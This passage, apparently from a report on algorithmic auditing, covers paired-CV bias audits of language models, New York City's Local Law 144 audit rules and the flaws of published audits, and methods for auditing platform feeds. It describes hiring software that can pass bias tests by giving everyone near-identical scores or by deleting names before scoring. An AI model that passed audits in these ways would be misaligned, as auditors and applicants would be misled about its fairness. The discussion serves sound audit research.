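Even with pairing, this result is borderline. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, calculates how often a result at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur if each split pair were equally likely to go either way. The simplest formula gives 4.6 per cent, which is significant at the 5 per cent level, but a common correction raises this to 5.7 per cent, which is not.

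A larger audit can resolve this. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, submitted 24,024 pairs to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. Among the split pairs, 953 favoured the white-sounding name and 443 the Black-sounding one. The gap of 2.12 points was close to the one in the example, but its confidence interval was narrower, from 1.82 to 2.43.

The simple formulas assume that each pair adds independent information. If the auditor had made all 1,000 pairs from a dozen CVs, the result would depend heavily on those dozen. Gao and colleagues created four pairs for each job advertisement, so they calculated their interval by resampling whole advertisements rather than individual pairs.

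The net gap also understates how often the name mattered. In the example, changing the name changed the outcome in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and in 40 of those the white-sounding name got the worse result. An employer who considers a 2-point gap small might still be troubled that one decision in ten depended on a name.

### Could a gap appear without discrimination?

Both versions of an application contain the same information, but an employer also has to guess what they leave out. Heckman and Siegelman showed in 1993 that these guesses can create a gap between two groups even if the employer believes they are equally able on average and holds them to the same standard.

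Suppose employers interview anyone whose perceived ability exceeds a fixed bar. Ability is the sum of what the CV shows and unobserved traits such as reliability. The unobserved traits are normally distributed with a mean of zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1.5 in group A and 1 in group B, the values Neumark uses in his simulations. If the auditor sends CVs that are 1 unit below the bar, applicants need unobserved traits above +1 to get an interview, and about 25 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B would get one. If the CVs are 1 unit above the bar, applicants are rejected only if their unobserved traits are below −1, so about 75 per cent of group A and 84 per cent of group B would get an interview. The same employers would seem to discriminate against group B in the first audit and against group A in the second.

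Neumark's correction requires CVs of varying quality. Better qualifications make less difference in the group with the wider spread, because unobserved traits matter more there. In the example, going from the weak CV to the strong one moves group B from −1 to +1 on the standard normal scale, but moves group A only from −0.67 to +0.67. Dividing the first change by the second gives 2 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5, which is the ratio of the standard deviations. Multiplying group A's values by 1.5 makes the two groups match, so the estimate of discrimination is zero. If employers had also held group B to a higher standard, a difference would remain.

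The correction assumes that employers use a fixed threshold and that the unobserved traits follow a known type of distribution. It also assumes that a given qualification adds as much to perceived ability in one group as in the other. That assumption would be wrong if employers discounted Black applicants' degrees. Researchers can partly check it by varying several qualifications, since each should give the same ratio between the two groups.

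When Neumark applied the correction to the 2004 experiment, the evidence of discrimination became stronger. The estimated effect of race on how employers valued applicants rose from 3 points to between 5 and 9. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) re-examined ten field experiments with suitable data, including that one. The results of the four housing studies held up. In the six job-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is fairly weak evidence against discrimination here, because the correction makes estimates much less precise. In the 2004 data, it raised the standard error from 0.6 points to about 4.

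Researchers also disagree about whether a gap caused by differences in spread counts as discrimination. Neumark knew of no legal writing that treated it as discrimination, and considered it an artefact of sending employers CVs within a narrow range of quality. Kline and colleagues hold that an employer has broken US civil rights law, at least nominally, if an applicant's perceived race influenced the decision to contact them. On that view, the employer's reasons don't matter once the test has shown that the name changed the decision.

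The objection is much weaker for a model that receives only the submitted text. The auditor has all of the model's input, and at fixed settings that produce consistent answers, the output depends only on that input. A difference within a pair is therefore the effect of the name on that CV's result, and the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about unobserved traits. Neumark similarly noted that if human employers all saw the same paper application and reasoned in the same way, they would all make the same decision, so his model of hiring has to include some random variation between firms.

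The results may still not generalise beyond the CVs tested. A model trained on human writing might have learned to judge white applicants more leniently when their CVs are weak, but not when their CVs are strong. An audit that used only weak CVs would then exaggerate the gap among typical applicants. The auditor should vary the quality of the CVs, as Neumark recommends, but can measure the gap at each level directly because software can process thousands of applications. Tools that also search for applicants online are harder to test, because fictitious people have no history to find.

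### What a name signals

In the United States, distinctive names vary with parents' income and education as well as with race. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites research showing that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if highly educated mothers in that group commonly give it to their children. A difference in how a system treats two names could therefore partly reflect assumptions about social class.

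Kline and colleagues compared contact rates for different first names within each combination of race and sex. They found no detectable differences, which suggests that employers mainly took the names as signals of race and sex. However, this comparison could not detect an assumption about class that employers made about all the Black names.

Language models may also respond to how common a name is. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. This makes the mix of names more realistic, but a preference for the white names could partly be a preference for common ones.

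The result of a matched-pair test can depend on how the inputs signal race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, and the choice of signal affected both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. A test that uses only names, for example, is therefore poor evidence about how a model treats dialect.

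### Discrimination through the details held fixed

According to Webster, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". If an auditor had changed only the name on one of these CVs, from Emily to Greg, both versions would still have contained the word and received the same penalty. The test would have found no gap, even though the tool was marking down women.

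Gaebler and colleagues point out that software could pass any test based on names by deleting them before scoring. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their teaching applications, a statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately. Previous jobs and ways of speaking can reveal much of the same information. Removing the clues also had little effect on the impact ratios for the real applicants.

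An auditor can partly address this by changing several related details together. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes replacing every feature the auditor considers a stand-in for a protected attribute with a value from the better-treated group, then scoring the application again. On public data, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the disparities considerably but did not remove them, because features that counted as merit were also correlated with the protected attributes. The method also misses any stand-in the auditor did not list.

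Deciding what to list is partly a value judgement. An auditor who sees a career break as a fair sign of less experience would keep it the same in both versions, while one who sees it as a stand-in for motherhood would change it along with the name. The two auditors could get different results from the same software without either making a technical mistake.

Most paired tests also stop at an early stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of hiring discrimination, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the first callback.

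### Why CV audits of language models disagree

Audits of language models have reached conflicting conclusions about which groups the models favour. The five audits below differ in almost every part of their design.

| Audit | Models | Applications and names | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 801 real teaching applications; 20 full names per group | Summarise the applicant, then rate from 1 to 5 | Ratings generally moderately higher for women and minority applicants |
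| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions; 20 first names per group | Select the 10% of CVs most similar to the job description | White names ahead in 85% of tests, Black names in 9%; men's names ahead in 52%, women's in 11% |
| Webster | 13 versions of eight chatbots | Three invented CVs; 18 names | Act as an experienced recruiter and rate from 1 to 100 | No consistent direction |
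| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | Invented profiles for 6,006 real job advertisements; names from earlier field experiments | Answer yes or no to a phone interview | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points; later models favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points or had no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage; 40 names | Rate from 1 to 5, answer yes or no, or rank four candidates | No gap by race or sex after correction for multiple tests |

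Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers report their results. Wilson and Caliskan's 85 per cent is the share of their 27 tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage. It doesn't measure the size of that advantage, and with enough CVs even a small one would be significant. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with a 2-point gap in callback rates.

Wilson and Caliskan also tested a different kind of model, called an embedding model, which converts each document into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar a CV is to a job description. Chatbots usually receive further training to make their answers more acceptable. Gaebler and colleagues think this training can prevent overt discrimination but leave less predictable biases. It may have less influence on an embedding model, which produces no written judgment of an applicant.

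Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of model matters, because they gave every model the same pairs and instructions. They suggest that changes in training methods after 2023 first overcorrected a bias towards white applicants and then brought models closer to neutrality. However, their only model from 2023 was GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues included others from that year, such as Claude 2, and found that models generally favoured women and minority applicants.

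The two audits reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues used a later version, gave it longer applications and asked for a summary and a rating instead of a single word. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal, but the summary alone probably doesn't explain it, because the pattern they found persisted when they left the summary out. It also persisted when they reworded the prompt or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance.

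The format of the question is another possible explanation. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same profiles and names in both formats and found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage. However, they allowed ties, so their result may not apply to audits that force the model to put identical candidates in order. When models saw otherwise identical applications side by side, they always tied them, even when the only difference was a hobby. Such an obvious test therefore can't detect racial bias, and the researchers had to spread the names across applications of different quality.

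Vohra and Ravikiran's overall result averages five models, so it could also hide a gap in one of them. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. A gap of that size would move the average by only about 0.2 points, which is within Vohra and Ravikiran's margin of error for yes-or-no decisions.

The choice of comparison also matters. Most audits compare one group with another, but Webster compared each named CV with a version that had no name. The fast version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified candidate about 19 points lower with Black men's names than with no name, and about 21 points lower with white men's names. An auditor who compared only the two groups of men would have found a small gap and missed the much larger penalty for having a name.

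None of the five audits tested a vendor's hiring product that an employer was using. Wilson and Caliskan explain that these systems are often proprietary, so researchers simulate them with models they can access. This weakens the claim that paired tests need no cooperation. An outsider can send applications to an employer, but may need the vendor's help to see the software's score.

### When equal scores are a bad sign

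In Webster's audit, the fast version of xAI's chatbot Grok looked almost perfectly fair, giving the finance and human resources CVs the same average scores whichever group's names they carried. Webster then tested whether the chatbots could recognise a suitable applicant. For a job as a human resources manager, Grok gave 92 out of 100 to an experienced human resources manager, 92 to a call-centre team manager and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three applicants 83, 61 and 24.

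Software that gives nearly everyone the same score will pass a paired test for race, sex or any other attribute, because changing an attribute barely changes the score. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". The audit would falsely reassure the employer, who would still have to choose between the tied applicants in some other way, which might be discriminatory.

An auditor can check whether the software responds to qualifications by including pairs that differ in something the job requires. If removing an accountant's only accounting qualification leaves the score unchanged, equal scores for men and women are not evidence of fair judgement. The changes need to be realistic, because software can respond to keywords without understanding them. Some of the chatbots Webster tested rated a service worker's CV noticeably differently when it included irrelevant finance terms, such as a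 mention of overhearing conversations about working capital.

Auditors can check their own analysis in a similar way. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to some of their rankings to see whether their method would find them. It recovered 0.48 of a gap of 0.50, but could not reliably detect gaps as small as those earlier researchers had reported.

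## Measuring outcomes in records of real decisions

In an outcome analysis, the auditor takes records of decisions the system has made, groups the applicants by sex, race or another attribute, and compares what share of each group advanced. Because the applicants are real, their CVs contain the details that tend to go with a person's sex or race, and the software may have reacted to any of them. For example, Amazon's experimental recruiting tool penalized the word "women's", which would have lowered the share of women who advanced, and the auditor would not have had to guess which word to test.

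Records can also cover steps that a test of the model leaves out. If they run from application to job offer, they show the combined effect of the model and steps around it, such as a recruiter reading only the first twenty names or a program losing the dates from two-column CVs.

The results can also support a disparate impact claim in US courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that hiring requirements that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this principle into civil rights law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. A worker bringing such a claim starts by showing that a practice led to unequal results, and selection rates from the employer's own files are direct evidence of that.

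### Why the gap arose and whether it was justified

Suppose again that software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The employer explains that the job requires a commercial driving licence, which 80 of the men and 64 of the women have. The software rejects everyone without a licence and advances 62.5 per cent of licence holders of each sex (50 ÷ 80 and 40 ÷ 64), so the licence requirement accounts for the whole gap.

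Whether this clears the employer depends on the job. A lorry driver needs the licence. For an office job, the requirement itself would be the unfair barrier, and an auditor who adjusted for it by comparing only licence holders would hide the problem. US law therefore lets an employer defend an unequal result by showing that the requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

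Selection records don't contain the answer to her question. The auditor would need other evidence, such as how well people did the job once hired, and even that would be incomplete because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The records also leave out people who never applied. If an advertisement put off most women, the few who applied anyway might advance at the same rate as men.

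The federal government now disputes whether unequal results should carry this much legal weight. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the Act or end private or state-law claims. An employer with a large gap in results could therefore still face a lawsuit, even if the EEOC did not pursue the case.

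### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer or employment agency may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The law places these duties on the employer, even though a vendor usually builds and maintains the software.

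The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce something like a score or ranking, which then helps decide who advances in hiring or promotion. The output must also meet one of three conditions:

- The employer relies on it alone.
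- The employer gives it more weight than any other factor.
- The employer uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of recruiters.

New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) illustrates the last condition with an example in which recruiters choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit". The law does not cover a program that only transcribes interviews or converts PDFs.

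If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor then converts these rates into impact ratios, separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

The median may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The required audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0. It would report the same ratio even if the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them were men, although the ratio for interviews would be 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

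The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records from real use of the tool. Test data, which covers everything else, is allowed only when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The published summary must then explain how the auditor obtained the test data. The rule does not require the records to come from New York. Based on the population figures in some audits, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the records came from elsewhere. They work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits.

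**Pooling across employers.** An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' combined records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives small employers a usable sample, but it can hide what happened at any one employer. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. Other employers using the same tool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. In the combined records, the rates are 50 per cent for men and 48 per cent for women, and the first employer can publish the resulting ratio of 0.96 as its audit result. Combining different jobs can also hide discrimination, according to a Stanford study described in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

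**Small groups.** The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and rate and justify the omission. Such an exclusion is reasonable because a single decision can change a small group's ratio considerably. In one of the city's sample audits, 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

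But a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to give reliable figures. A group that makes up 1.9 per cent of 100,000 records has 1,900 people, enough for a fairly precise estimate, yet the auditor can leave it out. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, groups of four people are above the 2 per cent threshold. Wright and colleagues found that published audits had omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios under this exception, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exception. Publishing every ratio with a confidence interval would show readers which figures were unreliable without leaving out any group.

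New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratios but doesn't set a minimum. In the city's example with 168 applicants, a tool scores people for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men. An employer could publish the resulting ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating the law. The employer might be violating other laws, but the agency that enforces the audit rule refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

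The audit calculation has stayed the same in 2026. In July, the city's rules website still listed the 2023 version as the adopted rule on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and it may now become stricter, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the enforcing agency has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

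New York's rule takes its race and sex categories from the federal reports that employers file on their workforces' demographics. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending those reports, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. If the reports end, the city might have to write its own definitions.

### What 116 published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool's use for a particular position.

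In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but chance can produce ratios that low even when a tool does not discriminate. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), and each compares a group with the group that had the highest rate. If a tool treated everyone alike and advanced 45 per cent of applicants in the long run, and each of the 14 combined groups had 100 applicants, chance alone would typically put the highest rate near 53 per cent and the lowest near 37 per cent, a ratio of about 0.68. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found was for sex alone. Racial bias could explain this, but so could the smaller size of the racial and combined groups.

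In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's definition, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which sometimes divided by a lower rate because of how it combined data. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio, which can hide a low one. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 45 per cent, dividing by 50 gives ratios of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Dividing by 60, as the city's definition requires, gives 1.0, 0.83 and 0.75.

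Test data caused a more basic problem. Only 16 per cent of the reports used it, but in some of those a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. If an auditor draws everyone's scores from the same range, the ratios in a large sample will be close to 1 even if the real tool rejects every woman. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Readers often lacked the information to interpret the results. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits or the date the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent. A few ratios also had the opposite meaning from the rest. One tool looked for plagiarism in applicants' work, so the groups it selected most often were worse off. Some vendors made sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public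 version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in each group.

### Bounds for missing data

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex. In 83 per cent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to report how many applicants have missing data but to leave them out of the ratios.

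Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and the group membership of another *x* applicants is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and none advanced, and highest if all *x* belong to it and all advanced. The true rate must therefore satisfy

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

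For example, an audit might cover 200 women and 200 men, with 100 of each advancing, plus 100 applicants of unknown sex. The reported rate for women is 50 per cent and the impact ratio is 1.0. The true rate for women could be anywhere from 33 per cent (100 ÷ 300), if all the applicants of unknown sex were women and none advanced, to 67 per cent (200 ÷ 300), if all were women and all advanced. The table shows the effect of different assumptions about these 100 applicants.

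| The 100 applicants of unknown sex | Women's rate | Men's rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women and 50 men, half of each advanced | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 100 women, none advanced | 33% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 100 women, all advanced | 67% | 50% | 1.33 |
| 50 women, none advanced; 50 men, half advanced | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 76 women, none advanced; 24 men, all advanced | 36% | 55% | 0.65 |

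Gerchick and colleagues changed one group's rate at a time and kept the others fixed, as in the second and third rows. Under the least favourable assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The true ratio can be slightly lower still if the missing applicants also raise the other group's rate, as in the last row.

The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so Gerchick and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. The share that might be below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. This figure is still pessimistic because it assumes, as in the fourth row, that none of the missing applicants in the group being checked had advanced. If the missing applicants had also advanced at the same rates as the known ones, the ratios would not have changed. Neither percentage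 is an estimate of how many tools had low ratios.

Employers could narrow the range because they know whether each applicant advanced, even if they don't know the applicant's sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report these outcomes. If 50 of the 100 missing applicants advanced, the lowest possible rate for women is 100 ÷ 250, or 40 per cent, and the highest is 150 ÷ 250, or 60 per cent. Reporting the outcomes would help less with the impact ratio, because the 50 who advanced could all be men and the 50 who did not could all be women. The men's rate would then be 60 per cent and the ratio 0.67. To rule this out, the employer would need to persuade more applicants to disclose their sex.

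### Employers that publish nothing

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Suppose an employer ranks applicants using a software score, a recruiter's rating and a skills test. If the weights are 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the score does not count for more than every other factor, so the law doesn't apply as long as the score never overrules anyone. If the weights are 41, 39 and 20 per cent, the score does count for more, and the employer needs an audit. The software would affect applicants almost the same way in both cases.

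In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues studied the results of this freedom. They asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

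The low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have hidden the report on its website. It might also have seen the results and decided not to publish them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

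The published audits may be an unusually favourable sample. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers with poor audit results have a financial reason not to publish them. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a plaintiff could use the published ratios as evidence. Employers with good results have less reason to withhold them, so a job seeker who reads only the published audits could conclude that hiring software is fairer than it is, even if every auditor calculated the ratios correctly.

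### When the system has the wrong target

Even with complete records, a system can be good at predicting the wrong thing. Some health-care models, for example, used cost as a stand-in for medical need. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) summarises a 2019 study of one such system, published in *Science*. Black patients tended to be much more ill than white patients with the same risk score. If the system had predicted need more directly, Black patients' share of those selected for extra care would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

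An impact ratio might not have revealed the problem. Suppose a hospital had 10,000 patients, of whom 1,200 were Black, and selected 300 for extra care. If 53 of the 300 (17.7 per cent) were Black, the selection rate would be 4.4 per cent for Black patients and 2.8 per cent for everyone else. Black patients would have an impact ratio of 1.0, the highest possible, even though correcting the target would give them about 140 of the places.

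The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. An auditor of hiring software similarly needs to check what the model was trained to predict. If a vendor trained its model to predict supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors rated women unfairly low, the model could predict the ratings accurately and still underrate women. Comparing its scores with more ratings from the same supervisors would not reveal the error. The auditor would need a measure of the work that did not depend on the supervisors' opinions, such as how many customers' problems each employee had solved.

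## Observing platforms from outside

Social media companies, search engines and advertising networks rarely give auditors a file of past decisions, as an employer can, so most outside auditors have to work from what the platform shows them. They also can't simply submit matched inputs, as they would to hiring software, because a feed depends on what its user did earlier. Every video someone watches can change the next recommendation, which then affects what they watch.

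Feeds also vary for no visible reason. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new accounts that performed the same actions at the same time. The hashtags on the videos shown to the two accounts overlapped by only 10 per cent on average. An auditor who changed one account's age and found different videos could easily mistake this variation for an effect of age.

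Users' own choices also make results harder to interpret. If someone's feed is full of conspiracy videos, the platform may have pushed them, or the user may have kept looking for them. According to interface, a think tank, a platform such as YouTube also combines several algorithms, so a person might start with its search engine and continue through its recommendations. An auditor needs to know which algorithm produced the result.

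### Six ways to collect evidence

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) first classified platform audits in *Auditing Algorithms: Research Methods for Detecting Discrimination on Internet Platforms*, which describes five designs: code audits, user surveys, scraping, simulated users (often called "sock puppets") and crowdsourced audits, in which real people collect the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) added queries through a platform's programming interface, which lets software request data directly. In data donation, a newer method related to the crowdsourced audit, users give researchers their own records.

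| Method | What the auditor controls | What remains unknown | Conclusion the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping: software copies what a web page displays | Which pages to load and when | What people with other histories would see | The page showed these items to this browser at this time |
| Interface queries | Search terms and dates | Who saw each post, and which posts the interface left out | The platform carried these posts |
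| Simulated users | An account's profile, history and behaviour | Whether real people behave this way | The platform showed this content to accounts that behaved this way |
| User surveys | The questions and whom to ask | What people forgot or never noticed | Users report a problem that deserves testing |
| Donated data | Whom to invite and what to record | How other users differ, and what donors would have watched without recommendations | These donors saw or watched this content |
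| Code review | Which components to trace | Missing models and settings, and whether the platform runs this code | The code contains this mechanism |

The interfaces that platforms provide for researchers can return an incomplete record. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one simulated account on Instagram and one on TikTok during election campaigns and recorded more than 4,000 posts. When they looked for the same posts through the research interfaces, they could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts.

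For much of the study, Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49 per cent of the Instagram posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5 per cent. Gaps left by deleted posts are harder to fix. Within weeks, only 54 per cent of the political posts in the TikTok sample were still online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. A researcher who queried the interface after an election could therefore underestimate how much political content people had seen.

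Surveys can uncover problems that no researcher thought to test for, but AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* points out that users may not be able to see some harms, such as discrimination. For example, a woman can't report that a platform didn't show her a job advertisement if she doesn't know the advertisement exists.

### Control against realism

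Simulated users give the auditor the most control. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 runs over 27 weeks. In each partisan run, a new account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok's For You feed supplied. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content aligned with their party than Democratic-trained accounts did.

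The accounts had no preferences beyond their training, so differences in what they chose to watch can't explain the gap. But the researchers could not determine whether TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it. They could classify only the videos that had transcripts, about 23 per cent of the distinct videos recommended.

An account that watches everything it is shown does not behave like a typical user. The simulated teenagers in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, each had a single interest, while most real teenagers have several. Auditors can also lose control of an experiment without noticing. After their TikTok audit, Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law. TikTok's records matched what the accounts had watched, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. An auditor could have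 concluded that liking a video has little effect, even though TikTok had never registered the likes.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make simulated users more realistic. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024 and had a language model decide whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The model played 14 personas based on census data and political surveys. Each persona had 80 accounts with the same instructions, but the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location that some of them showed to X. They wanted to measure

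Δ = E(Y | s₁, π) − E(Y | s₀, π).

Y is a feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average over many accounts. The profile values s₁ and s₀ could be ages 55 and 25, and π is the persona's fixed way of responding to posts. Because π is the same for both profiles, Δ measures X's response to the profile, including indirect effects such as an account liking different posts because X showed it different posts.

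Changing the profile made little difference on average across all personas. Individual personas showed statistically significant effects in both directions, about twice as often as chance would predict. This suggests that roughly half of these effects were real, though it is not possible to tell which ones.

Any quirks in how the language model imitates people should largely cancel out in this comparison, because both groups of accounts share them. They matter more for another of the study's findings, that X's algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning content relative to its chronological feed. How far this finding applies to real users depends on how closely their likes and follows match those of the personas.

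Donated data come from real users of the platform, but a viewing history shows only what they watched, not the recommendations they ignored. A browser extension can record both, although *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found only two recent studies that had used one. Donors are also volunteers, and people who watch a lot of extreme political content are rare and unlikely to sign up.

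Some researchers combine real people with controlled conditions. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) used results from real users' YouTube accounts, but the researchers chose the searches and videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, real viewers chose what to watch from options the researchers controlled. One group was mostly offered videos from the same political side as the last one they had watched, and the other was offered an equal mix. This design can show how recommendations affect people's attitudes, which simulated users can't, but each viewer chose at most five videos in a single session.

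### How the method changed the answer on YouTube

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether YouTube steers people towards political extremes. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested how much the audit method matters by changing one part of a simulated-user audit at a time. They trained accounts on 32 videos, played one more "seed" video, and followed five paths through the recommendations, each ten videos long. They ran the versions being compared at the same time, so that changes in YouTube's catalogue would affect both. They also subtracted the variation between identical accounts.

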